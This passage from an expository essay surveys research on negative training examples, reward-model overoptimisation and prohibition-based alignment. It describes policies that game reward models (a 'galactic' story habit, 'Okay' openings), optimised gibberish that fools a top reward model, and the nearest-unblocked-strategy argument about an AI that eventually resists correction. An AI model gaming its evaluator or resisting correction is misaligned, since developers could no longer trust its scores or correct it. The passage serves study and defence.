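
| Method applied after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
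|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |

*Steering* shifts a model's internal activity, as it writes, away from a pattern associated with toxicity. Li and colleagues found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the model whose training data included 4chan text, which may be why steering worked better on that model. The benefit from steering shrank when 4chan text made up more than about 10% of the training data.

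In this study, removing the negatives made the untreated model less toxic but the treated one more toxic. Li and colleagues did not test adding positives, so their results can't show whether that would have mattered more than removing negatives. The models trained with 4chan text also had more training text in total, because the amount of clean text stayed the same.

A third approach is to rewrite the bad text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn harmful web pages into explanations of what was wrong with them. One page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The model turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives a reason. Together with filtering and a tag for harmful passages, these changes cut the success rate of harmful requests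 from 38.8% to 8.4%. Because the methods were combined, we can't tell from this figure how much the rewriting contributed.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, compared removing harmful text alone with also adding examples of how to handle it (the rewritten text, refusals and tags). They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text and added the examples from the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. With ordinary sampling, the models that never got the examples were the least safe straight after pretraining, and those that got them after 20% or 60% of training were the safest.

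A difference in training text may explain why these results differ from Enkhbayar's, even though the rewritten pages also warn about bad behaviour. Maini and colleagues required every sentence of a rewritten page to be safe when read on its own, so their model learned to predict explanations and refusals, while Enkhbayar's learned to predict the vulnerable code itself. Enkhbayar's prose descriptions, which left out the code, were also much less harmful than the marked code, though they still doubled the rate of vulnerable outputs.

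### When a described negative works as a negative

Labelling bad text with a warning can also work if developers control the label when they use the model. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues labelled each piece of training text based on a reward model's score. The model learned what kind of text follows each label, and the researchers then prompted it with the label for good text. This reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later account of the work, lists the alternatives they compared, including filtering the data and the unlikelihood penalty. None of the alternatives was better at both avoiding bad text and preserving the model's abilities.

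Bad text does less damage here because the model learns to associate it with a label that developers never use. Enkhbayar's prompts contained no label for good code, so the model could still write the warning and then the flaw. Maini and colleagues instead use their label to detect harmful text. They inserted a token meaning "potentially unsafe" at random points in harmful passages. As the model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations and drops those that the model is likely to follow with the token.

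Labelling toxic training text does not always make a model much less toxic. Li and colleagues also tried an earlier method that labels each training passage as toxic or non-toxic and has the model write after the "non-toxic" label. It lowered toxicity from 41.40 to 18.99 on their first set of prompts, but only from 31.15 to 30.09 on a second.

The label can also be an instruction to misbehave. In *inoculation prompting*, developers train a model on bad examples under a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, then remove the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained to write insecure code under a prompt that called them malicious and evil. Training on such code can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, but the inoculated models very rarely did so by default. They had still learned the behaviour, and the prompt "You are evil" easily brought it out. Even "You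 write secure code" did so to some extent.

A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), sketches a mathematical model of the method. The number *k* measures how much of a change learned under the instruction carries over to prompts without it, with *k* = 1 meaning all of it. Suppose a language model writes insecure code 10% of the time by default and 80% of the time when told to, and every training example is insecure. Training without the instruction can raise the default rate by 90 points. With the instruction, the model has 20 points left to learn, so if *k* is 0.5, the default rate rises by 10 points. An instruction can therefore help in two ways, by leaving the model less to learn and by limiting how much of what it learns carries over to other prompts.

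Sutradhar and Roger (2026) provide related evidence in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. They tried to make a model accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt by training it on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document placed after a tag that stated its fact. The model learned to act on new facts in the tag, but it mostly kept its ability to tell real things from invented ones. Models trained on untagged documents about a single false fact lost that ability. The tag may not fully explain the difference, because the untagged models saw 10,000 documents about their one fact, while the tagged model saw a few hundred about each of its facts.

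A penalty on bad answers the model has written needs no label, but it has to apply in the right context. To target the dangerous behaviour, it should apply to "wait a week before calling a doctor" when the model writes this as a reply to the parent. Penalising the same words inside a medical warning would teach the model not to write the warning.

Without a label or a penalty, a warning's effect depends on what the model already knows. Slocum and colleagues' notices worked against claims that contradicted basic science, which the model had strong reasons to doubt. But such knowledge may not be enough, since Penman's notices made no difference to the claim about Ed Sheeran. Understanding the warning is not enough either, since Slocum and colleagues' model understood the notices when asked about them. In Penman's experiments, the model treated the claim as false only after training that used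 example answers treating it as false.

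## What happens when a system searches where no negatives were given?

Warnings, penalties and contrast pairs all concern mistakes that somebody has already seen or imagined. A system that writes answers or plans can produce outputs unlike anything in the training data, and a classifier or reward model will still score them. Those scores may be badly wrong because no label directly covers such outputs. This does little harm while such outputs are rare, but a system that searches for the highest score can make them common.

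Suppose a classifier sorts items by 20 yes-or-no features. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations, so 10,000 labelled examples cover at most 1% of them. The classifier still has to assign every combination to a class. For most combinations, the result depends on how the classifier happens to extend the pattern it found in the examples.

A classifier's confidence doesn't have to fall as items become less like its training data. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs by a single measurement, *x*, which was close to 1 for the cats in training and close to −1 for the dogs. It has learned to compute the probability of "cat" as σ(4*x*), where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. A typical cat gets 98%. An item at *x* = 10 resembles no animal in the training data, yet the classifier gives it a probability of almost exactly 100%. A search for the item most certain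 to be a cat would therefore move to values of *x* larger than any real cat's.

### Images that fool a classifier

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran such a search on two networks. One recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the other sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The search made random changes to images and kept a changed image whenever the network gave it a higher confidence score for a class than the best image so far for that class. The search did not check whether a person could recognise the result.

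For the digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder. Changing individual pixels gave a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, but building images out of regular patterns gave 88.11% after 5,000. Many of these images contained a distinctive feature of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". That was enough because the network had only learned to tell baseballs from 999 other classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such a network assigns each class a region far larger than the one its training examples occupy, and that images deep inside that region get high confidence however odd they look.

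To fix this, the researchers added the fooling images as negatives in a new class, retrained the network, and searched again. This failed on MNIST. After 15 iterations, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and the search still found new ones that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round of retraining reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%.

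Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the results differ because images built from regular patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. They also tested the retrained ImageNet network on 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same pattern-building technique, and it classified 45 as "fooling". The network had therefore learned, at least in part, to recognise how an image was made, much as some retrievers learned to recognise machine-written negatives.

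This shared property let 9,000 negatives exclude many images the network had never seen, which is what Dignāga's common property of non-cows was supposed to do. But it was the wrong property, because it excluded recognisable pictures and might not exclude unrecognisable ones made in another way. The researchers' third technique, which follows the network's own gradient, had fooled the original network with 99.99% confidence. The improvement from 88.1% to 11.7% doesn't show that the retrained network would resist this technique.

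### When the score rises and quality falls

Training a policy against a reward model is also a search for high scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this search affects quality. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

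Two formulas fit the gold score well. One is for *best-of-n*, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and the other is for reinforcement learning:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.4, best-of-*n* gives its highest gold score with about 12 draws. With about 1,400 draws, the selected answers are no better on average than a single random one.

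Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, stronger optimisation would raise the gold score less than the proxy score, but would never lower it. If the noise had the same variance as the gold score, each extra point on the proxy would still raise the gold score by half a point on average. More likely, the proxy makes systematic errors about answers far from its training data.

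More comparisons and larger proxies both helped. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the experiments gave no explicit law for the amount of data, so a developer can't use them to calculate how many more labels would delay the fall by a given amount. The problem also occurs in methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

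Recent reward models still have such errors. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked the model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They used reinforcement learning to train another model to find meaningless text that scored highly. In the more successful version of the attack, the gibberish averaged 43.78, compared with 17.48 for GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, and all 800 samples outscored the corresponding GPT-5 answer. Random gibberish averaged −3.42 and never outscored GPT-5's answer. The reward model therefore scores most nonsense correctly, and a developer would need a search to find the exceptions, because tests on random nonsense would show nothing wrong.

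### Training reward models on what the search finds

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, turned the results of such a search into negatives. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacking policy to write answers that score highly on the target reward model and poorly on a second one. The disagreement suggests that the answer is unusual and bad. In tests on three leading reward models, human judges confirmed 79% to 100% of the attacks by preferring an ordinary answer to the one the reward model had scored higher. One reward model overrated answers that just repeated the prompt, another overrated long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third overrated answers without punctuation.

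The researchers then added about 1,000 contrast pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer as the winner and an attack as the loser, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with a conventional one. In the experiment with a gold model, peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality fell later.

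Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too similar to one another. They also note that the method misses any bad answer that both reward models overrate. The attack's failure after two rounds is therefore weak evidence that no exploits remained.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained with adversarially trained reward models drifted less from their starting point, and that a language model judge preferred their answers. The reward model with the strongest adversarial training did worse than the ordinary one on held-out data but still produced a better policy. Accuracy on ordinary answers is evidently a poor guide to how well a reward model will work when a policy is trained against it.

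*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) adds exclusion rules during policy training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers and their scores. It looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to score highly, and it can write one new penalty. A smaller model checks every answer against the current penalties, and an answer loses 0.5 points for each violation. A penalty lapses when the sampled answers no longer trigger it.

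They tested the method, Dynalize, on counselling conversations and short stories, using an outside benchmark to measure quality in each:

| Training for 200 steps | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The penalties raised both the best and the final score, so they did more than delay the decline. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered, but the policy still exploited it. Adding penalties during training still helped. The two successful rounds in Adv-RM therefore look less conclusive, since a policy in training can find exploits that an earlier attack missed.

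### The nearest unblocked strategy

Alignment researchers predicted this pattern well before these experiments. They argued that if a system pursues a faulty goal and its developers forbid the worst result, it will move to the best remaining option under the same goal, which will probably be very similar to the forbidden one. They call this option the *nearest unblocked strategy*. In their main example, an AI told to make people happy plans to give them heroin. When its developers penalise heroin, it plans to use cocaine. They then penalise all known drugs, so it plans to invent a new one.

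The same thing can happen with the parent of a feverish baby. Suppose a reward model scores each reply by its real quality plus an undeserved bonus for sounding reassuring:

| Reply begins | Quality | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't worry, fevers are normal" | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| "This is very common and will pass" | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| "Most babies are fine by morning" | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| "How old is your baby?" | 5 | 0 | 5 |

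If the developers penalise "don't worry", the policy switches to the second reply, and if they penalise that, it switches to the third. Three penalties are enough here because the table has only three bad replies, but a real language has thousands of ways to reassure someone. Removing the bonus would fix all the bad replies at once.

The argument assumes a search strong enough to find the alternatives. The experiments support this, since random gibberish never beat GPT-5's answers and optimised gibberish nearly always did. But a larger policy is not necessarily better at exploiting a reward model. Gao and colleagues expected a policy with 6 billion parameters to overoptimise faster than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. The argument also assumes a domain with too many options to check, unlike noughts and crosses, where a developer could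 examine every alternative to a forbidden move.

The argument also assumes that the faulty goal stays in place while the penalties accumulate. Dynalize works this way, with a fixed reward model and a growing list of penalties, and it improved the results. This counters the objection that no sensible developer would build such a system because maximising a faulty goal minus a list of exceptions looks hopeless. But Dynalize also shows the predicted weakness. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it grew in the same way despite the penalties already in force, until a penalty explicitly covered that opening.

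The argument therefore gives good reason to expect new exploits after each patch, but not to think patching is useless. By the end of training, the penalised policy broke fewer than two of the discovered rules per counselling reply, while the unpenalised one broke more than four. The experiment doesn't show that each new exploit was close to the last one, as "nearest" implies. A counselling model that overuses "Okay" is also a much milder problem than the system in the heroin example, which keeps gaining abilities and eventually resists correction.

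The third assumption is that a patch blocks particular results without addressing their common cause. Some recent methods try to address the cause. *HARVE* (2026) compares a small number of good answers with matched answers that exploit a reward model. It finds directions in the reward model's internal activity that separate the two, then removes their influence on the score. This worked better than fine-tuning in tests on eight reward models. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) has an adversary attack each grading checklist before training begins. It then repairs the checklist and uses the exploits to change how a language model writes later ones. Most of the exploits it found came from loose wording and missing penalties for wrong content.

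A policy may still exploit a reward model that developers keep updating. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the policy and its evaluator can settle into a form of exploitation that is just harder to detect.

### Drawing the boundary around the good cases

A developer can make the system reject anything too unlike the known positives, rather than trying to find every kind of negative. *One-class classification* does this with positives alone. One version treats each item as a point in space, finds the smallest sphere that contains most of the positives, and rejects items outside it. Another estimates how densely the positives fill each part of the space and rejects items where the density is low. Both would reject the strange "cat" at *x* = 10, although nobody had labelled anything like it as a negative.

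Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) proposed a related goal, the *conservative concept*, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Suppose an AI has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and has to make a screwdriver. The simplest rule that separates the two groups might also accept a tiny screwdriver, which could be the cheapest to produce. The narrowest rule would accept only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the data, so the AI could never make a new one. A conservative concept should fall between these two rules.

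Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an online article on the same idea, illustrates the choice with numbers. A learner hears that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in the category and that 4, 14 and 28 are out. At least four rules fit:

| Rule | Is 7 in? | Is 9 in? | Is 21 in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | Yes | No | No |
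| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | No | No | No |

All four rules reject every negative, so the negatives can't help the learner choose among them. A learner that favors simplicity picks the first rule, which also accepts enormous odd numbers unlike any in the examples. One that favors rules that are both simple and narrow picks the second or third.

Arbital also describes an AI that has to make a safe burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things. If it looks only for a simple rule that separates the two groups, it has no reason to exclude poison. Adding a burrito with botulinum toxin as a negative example might not teach it to avoid ricin, and adding one with ricin as well might not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. But none of the five good burritos contained poison, so a narrow enough rule drawn around them excludes all three, along with poisons nobody thought of.

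Dignāga relied on exclusion because no one could go through all the positive cases. In the burrito problem, no one could list all the negatives, so the system uses a few positives and a narrow default instead. This works only if the system's description of a burrito includes something that poison would change. A poisoned burrito and a safe one can look the same in a photograph, so under Arbital's proposal, the rule should cover the burritos themselves rather than images of them.

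A narrow rule can still include terrible cases. In Arbital's example, an AI that has to produce smiles and prefers familiar methods would not invent a new drug, but it might use an existing one such as heroin. A powerful search could also find a dangerous case among those the rule allows. Taylor and colleagues admit that nobody has worked out exactly what makes a concept reasonably conservative.

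Estimating the probability density of images doesn't fully solve the problem either. Nguyen and colleagues hoped that models that do this would be harder to fool, since they could assign a low probability to fooling images. Researchers later found that some such models, trained on photographs of objects, assign higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to their training photographs.

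### The cost of rejecting the unusual

All these methods reject some good cases. If a one-class classifier sets its boundary to contain 95% of the positives, it rejects about one good case in 20. It can reject many more if it checks many features separately. If it checks 20 independent features and 95% of good cases pass each check, only about 36% pass all 20. To accept 95% overall, each check would have to accept about 99.7% of good cases, and these looser checks would also accept more bad ones.

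The rejected cases are often those where a good answer matters most. A set of approved replies about feverish children would mostly concern otherwise healthy children. If a child has a rare metabolic disorder, the right advice may be to go to hospital even for a mild fever, and a classifier built around the approved replies could reject that advice as unusual.

This is also a problem for reinforcement learning, which is supposed to find better answers than those in the data. A reward model that gives low scores to everything unfamiliar would give them to those answers too. The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, has a similar drawback. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early and gave no better gold score at a given distance from the start. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

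### Asking when the candidates disagree

A system can avoid some of these losses by passing doubtful cases to a person. Taylor and colleagues describe a framework called KWIK, for "knows what it knows", which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence. It classifies a case only when they all agree, and otherwise asks for a label.

In the earlier example with the numbers from 1 to 10, where 6 is in and 2 and 9 are out, twelve runs remain possible. They all include 6 and exclude 1, 2, 9 and 10, so the learner can classify those numbers. It has to ask about 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and after at most five more labels it will know the whole category without having made a mistake.

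This guarantee depends on the learner's assumptions. If the category could be any set of numbers, the labels given so far would not settle whether any other number is in, and the learner would have to ask about every one. If the learner wrongly assumes that the category is an unbroken run and is told that 6 and 8 are in, it would accept 7 without asking, even if 7 is out. Taylor and colleagues report that efficient versions exist only for simple families of hypotheses. Useful guarantees also require one of those hypotheses to be correct.

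Developers can approximate the method by training several networks and treating disagreement as a sign of doubt. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with two reward models. Disagreement was almost unrelated to quality on ordinary answers (a correlation of −0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on the answers their attack produced. Large disagreements are therefore a useful warning, but a system that abstained at every small one would bother people for little benefit.

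Different networks can also make the same mistake. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would fool three networks with different designs, scoring each image by the networks' average confidence. They still found fooling images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, which means each network's confidence was at least 70%.

### Training on broad outliers

Developers can also supply negatives in bulk, without looking for the system's particular weaknesses. In *outlier exposure*, a classifier trains on its usual labelled images and a large, varied collection of unrelated ones. It learns to spread its confidence evenly across the classes for the unrelated images, giving each class 10% if there are ten. The boundary doesn't have to fit tightly around the positives, because the classifier has examples on both sides of it, so the classifier may accept more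 unusual good cases than a one-class classifier does. But it can still accept strange cases that differ from everything in the collection, and reject good ones that resemble images in it.

A method called RRM applies a similar idea to reward models by adding comparisons with random answers taken from other prompts. An answer about tax law, for example, is a broad outlier for a question about a baby's fever. Bukharin and colleagues found RRM a strong competitor to their own method, Adv-RM, but policy training was much more stable with Adv-RM's adversarial negatives. However, two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 hours of processor time, compared with 224 for conventional training, whereas RRM's random answers are already in the dataset.

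## Can a list of prohibitions be finite and complete?

In the experiments with reward models, penalising one exploit often left others that the policy could find. Cheng nevertheless argues that a list of prohibitions could in principle be complete. To make this argument, Cheng compares two questions that developers might ask an annotator: "Which response is better?" and "What is wrong with this response?"

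Which response is better depends on many things at once. How much the reader already knows affects both the right amount of detail and what counts as helpful, and what counts as helpful affects what counts as concise. Cheng calls preferences "continuously coupled" because the best choice on each dimension depends on all the others, and concludes that no finite set of rules or examples can specify them. A comparison reduces all of this to a single choice between two responses. On this view, that choice often still reflects a surface feature such as agreement with the user, and collecting more comparisons won't solve the problem.

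Asking "What is wrong with this response?" produces a list of faults, such as contradictions or ignoring the requested format. Cheng holds that prohibitions against such faults accumulate because they are independent of one another, discrete, verifiable and stable. Adding a new prohibition never readmits a response that an earlier one removed, and the list eventually leaves only roughly acceptable responses. Comparisons don't accumulate like this, because people may prefer A to B in one context and B to A in another.

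Cheng would use prohibitions only for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and leave the rest to preference training. The paper reports no new experiments, so its argument depends on its premises and on other researchers' results.

### What KTO and Constitutional AI train on

Two of the methods Cheng cites use more positive evidence than Cheng's argument implies. One is KTO, which uses desirable answers as well as undesirable ones. Cheng thinks it makes sense for such a method to weight losses more heavily than gains, because an "undesirable" label excludes a whole region of responses while a "desirable" label picks out one point. But either label applies to only one answer, and it affects a region only if the model generalises from it.

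KTO also gives desirable and undesirable answers equal weight by default. When Ethayarajh and colleagues counted undesirable answers twice as much as desirable ones, the model's score fell from 52.6 to 30.5 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and from 53.5 to 47.0 on school mathematics. Doubling the weight of desirable answers instead lowered the scores to 45.3 and 43.0. Scores on a programming test rose slightly in both cases. These results favour a rough balance, at least on tests that reward good answers.

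Constitutional AI is more central to the argument, because Cheng presents it as a template for teaching by prohibition. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages of training. In the first, a model that is helpful but not yet harmless receives a request such as "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?" It helps, criticises its reply in the light of a written principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten replies and on helpful answers to ordinary requests, so the training examples in this stage are all positive.

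In the second stage, the new model writes pairs of replies to harmful requests, and another model picks the better one according to a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The researchers combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train a reward model, which then guided reinforcement learning. One principle is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". This positive description is harder for a judge to check than Cheng's example, whether a response contains instructions for making weapons.

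Bai and colleagues also varied the number of principles and found no significant effect on how harmless the rewritten replies were. If each principle ruled out more bad replies, one would expect adding principles to help somewhat. However, many of the principles overlapped, and each revision applied only one of them, so the experiment did not really test whether their effects add up.

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared positively and negatively worded principles. They had a language model apply each of 185 principles, such as "Choose the response that is most reliable" and "Choose the response that is least unreliable", to 1,800 conversations in which one of two replies was already marked as preferred. The positively worded principles matched people's preferences more closely. But after training on a set of principles, models followed the negatively worded ones well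 and struggled with the positive ones.

The result after training gives Cheng's advice some practical support, since a rule is little use if the model doesn't follow it. But the first result suggests that negative wording is worse at picking out what people want. "Most reliable" and "least unreliable" describe the same reply, so any difference between them comes from how a model interprets the words rather than from a structural difference between preferences and prohibitions.

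Kyrychenko and colleagues also cut a set of 58 principles to 15 and still got strong results on safety benchmarks. This suggests that a short list may be enough, though a benchmark can only detect the faults its designers thought to test for.

### Does "harmful" mean the same thing everywhere?

Some errors are as stable as Cheng says. Calling Paris the capital of Germany is wrong no matter who asks. But harm often depends on context. A single 200-milligram dose of paracetamol is ordinary for a child who weighs 16 kilograms but well over twice the usual maximum for a 5-kilogram baby. Code that a thief could use as malware may be a test sample for an antivirus company. Giving out a home address may violate someone's privacy, unless the person asking lives there.

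A developer can make the rule about paracetamol stable by including the context, as in "do not recommend more than 15 milligrams per kilogram in one dose". But the same technique works for preferences. "Give more detail to readers who know less" is stable because it states how the right amount of detail depends on the reader. In both cases, the developer has to know which features of the context matter.

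Facts can change too. Kazakhstan's capital was called Astana until 2019, Nur-Sultan until 2022, and then Astana again, so a list of false statements compiled in 2021 would now forbid the right answer. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes "constancy" as one criterion for judging the principles that guide AI systems, and warns that changing circumstances can invalidate a principle even if its original moral purpose was sound. A more general rule, such as "do not state what is false", would still apply after the name changed, but whoever applied it would need to know what is currently true.

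### Silence breaks no rule

Bai and colleagues point out that an assistant answering every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless. An empty reply contains no false statements, contradictions or malware. A list that forbids only acts therefore never rules out an empty reply, however long the list gets.

Developers can exclude unhelpful replies by adding "do not be unhelpful" to the list of prohibitions. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, a philosophical and experimental study of how people learn moral rules, Gaus and Nichols (2017) likewise translate requirements in general into prohibitions on failing to do what is required. Any positive demand can then go on the list, but it remains just as hard to specify. For example, a judge still has to know what a helpful reply would contain to tell whether a reply is unhelpful.

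Cheng avoids this difficulty by leaving helpfulness off the list. But safety sometimes requires a helpful answer. If the parent of a newborn with a fever gets the reply "I can't answer that", the baby may reach a doctor too late.

Forbidding omissions also makes conflicts possible. Prohibitions on acts alone can't rule out every option, because an assistant can obey them all by staying silent. Suppose, though, that an assistant must not reveal what a client has told it in confidence, and must not fail to warn anyone whose life is threatened. The client says that he plans to kill his neighbour, and the neighbour asks the assistant whether she is in danger. The assistant can't warn her without breaking the first rule, or stay silent without breaking the second. Cheng is right that adding the second rule doesn't permit anything the first prohibited, but in this case the two rules together prohibit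 every option.

The usual solution is an exception, such as "keep confidences unless someone's life is at risk". This permits some replies that the original rule banned, so adding to the list no longer only shrinks the set of permitted replies. The rule about confidences also now depends on the rule about threats. *Beyond Preferences* accordingly lists coherence, the absence of contradictions between principles, as something to evaluate in a constitution rather than assume.

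### How much does the list have to exclude?

Suppose a model could give 1,000,000 different replies to the worried parent, and 1,000 of them are good. The table shows what happens as prohibitions remove more of the bad replies, assuming they never remove a good one.

| Bad replies banned | Bad replies left | Share of the remaining replies that are good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 99,900 | 1.0% |
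| 99% | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 50% |
| 99.989% | 110 | 90% |

Suppose a prompt has a million possible bad replies and a thousand good ones. If a list bans 99% of the bad replies, a random choice from what remains will still be bad ten times out of eleven. The number of prohibitions needed to make that choice good 90% of the time depends on how general they are. If each one bans half of the bad replies that the others have missed, 14 are enough. If each bans 1% of them, the developer needs about 900, and if each bans just ten, nearly 100,000.

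The set of permitted replies can also keep shrinking forever and still contain bad replies. Suppose replies are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every odd-numbered reply is bad. A developer who bans 3, 7, 11 and every fourth number after that removes a bad reply each time but never bans 1, 5 or 9. Cheng's observation that prohibitions only narrow the set therefore does not show that they converge on acceptable replies.

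A language model doesn't choose replies at random. If 60% of its replies are already good, and prohibitions remove 99% of the probability it gives to bad ones, then 99.3% of its replies will be good. A system that searches for high scores instead tends to find the bad replies that no prohibition covers, as expected from the argument about the nearest unblocked strategy.

### Is it shorter to describe what is bad?

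Any test for a category can also test for its complement if the answer is reversed. Adding a single "not" to a computer program that recognises acceptable replies makes it recognise unacceptable ones, so the shortest programs for the two tasks have almost the same length. If no finite set of rules could separate acceptable replies from the rest, no finite set of prohibitions could either.

Cheng doesn't quite contradict this, because the paper's question "Which response is better?" concerns a ranking of all possible responses, while "What is wrong?" concerns only the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable ones. Describing that boundary takes less information than a full ranking, whether one describes what is acceptable or what is unacceptable. This is a good reason for developers to collect judgements of acceptability instead of comparisons, but it is equally a reason to collect approvals.

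A list of prohibitions can still be shorter than a list of permissions if the developer has to write the lists in a particular form. Suppose a hospital stocks 40 medicines that form 20 pairs, and the two medicines in each pair are dangerous together. Twenty prohibitions of the form "never combine these two" are enough. A list of permissions that gave the largest safe combinations, each with one medicine from every pair, would need 2²⁰ entries, or just over a million.

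In other cases, the list of permissions is shorter. Suppose a border officer may admit anyone who holds both documents in at least one of 20 pairs, each made up of a passport and its matching visa. Twenty permissions describe this rule. Expressing it with prohibitions of the form "admit no one who lacks all of these documents" would require one for every way of choosing one document from each pair, again just over a million.

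The case for a short list of prohibitions therefore requires unacceptable replies to be more like the dangerous medicines than the missing documents. This is plausible for some faults, such as recommending a lethal dose, which makes a reply unacceptable whatever else it contains. But a reply may also fail because it does none of several things that would each have been enough, such as asking the baby's age, covering each likely age, or sending the parent straight to a doctor. In such cases, it is easier to list the ways a reply can succeed than the ways it can fail.

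### What a single violation can prove

Cheng also appeals to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never verify it. By this reasoning, one leaked password proves that an AI system does not always protect passwords, but no finite record of good behaviour proves that it always will.

Reversing the answer doesn't remove this asymmetry, because the test can only give one of its two answers. Suppose someone runs a computer program to find out whether it ever prints a certain word. If it does, the observer will eventually see the word. Until then, the program might still print it later, and computer scientists have proved that no general method can settle the question for every program. In this sense, violations can be easier to confirm than safety. The detector of false statements that Karbasi and colleagues studied has the same property.

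The asymmetry comes from the word "always", not from the rule being negative. "Always ask how old the baby is" is a positive requirement, yet one reply that doesn't ask is enough to show a violation. The asymmetry is reversed for "the assistant will eventually find the bug", since success would confirm the claim but no finite wait could refute it. Popper's point also gives prohibitions little advantage in judging a single reply, because a reply is finite and a judge with a clear standard can confirm either that it is acceptable or that it isn't.

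Popper's argument also applies to the claim that a list is complete, because this is a universal claim that every unacceptable reply breaks at least one rule. No number of tests can prove it, but one unacceptable reply that breaks no rule would refute it. Testing can still put an upper limit on how often such replies occur. If a developer checks 3,000 randomly chosen replies and finds none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one reply in 1,000 fails in this way. This limit holds only while users keep making the same kinds of request and nobody searches for exceptions.

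### What people assume when the rules run out

An incomplete list needs a default for the cases it doesn't cover. The default can be to permit whatever isn't forbidden, which Gaus and Nichols call *natural liberty*, or to forbid whatever isn't permitted, which they call *residual prohibition*. Most countries apply natural liberty to novels and residual prohibition to new medicines.

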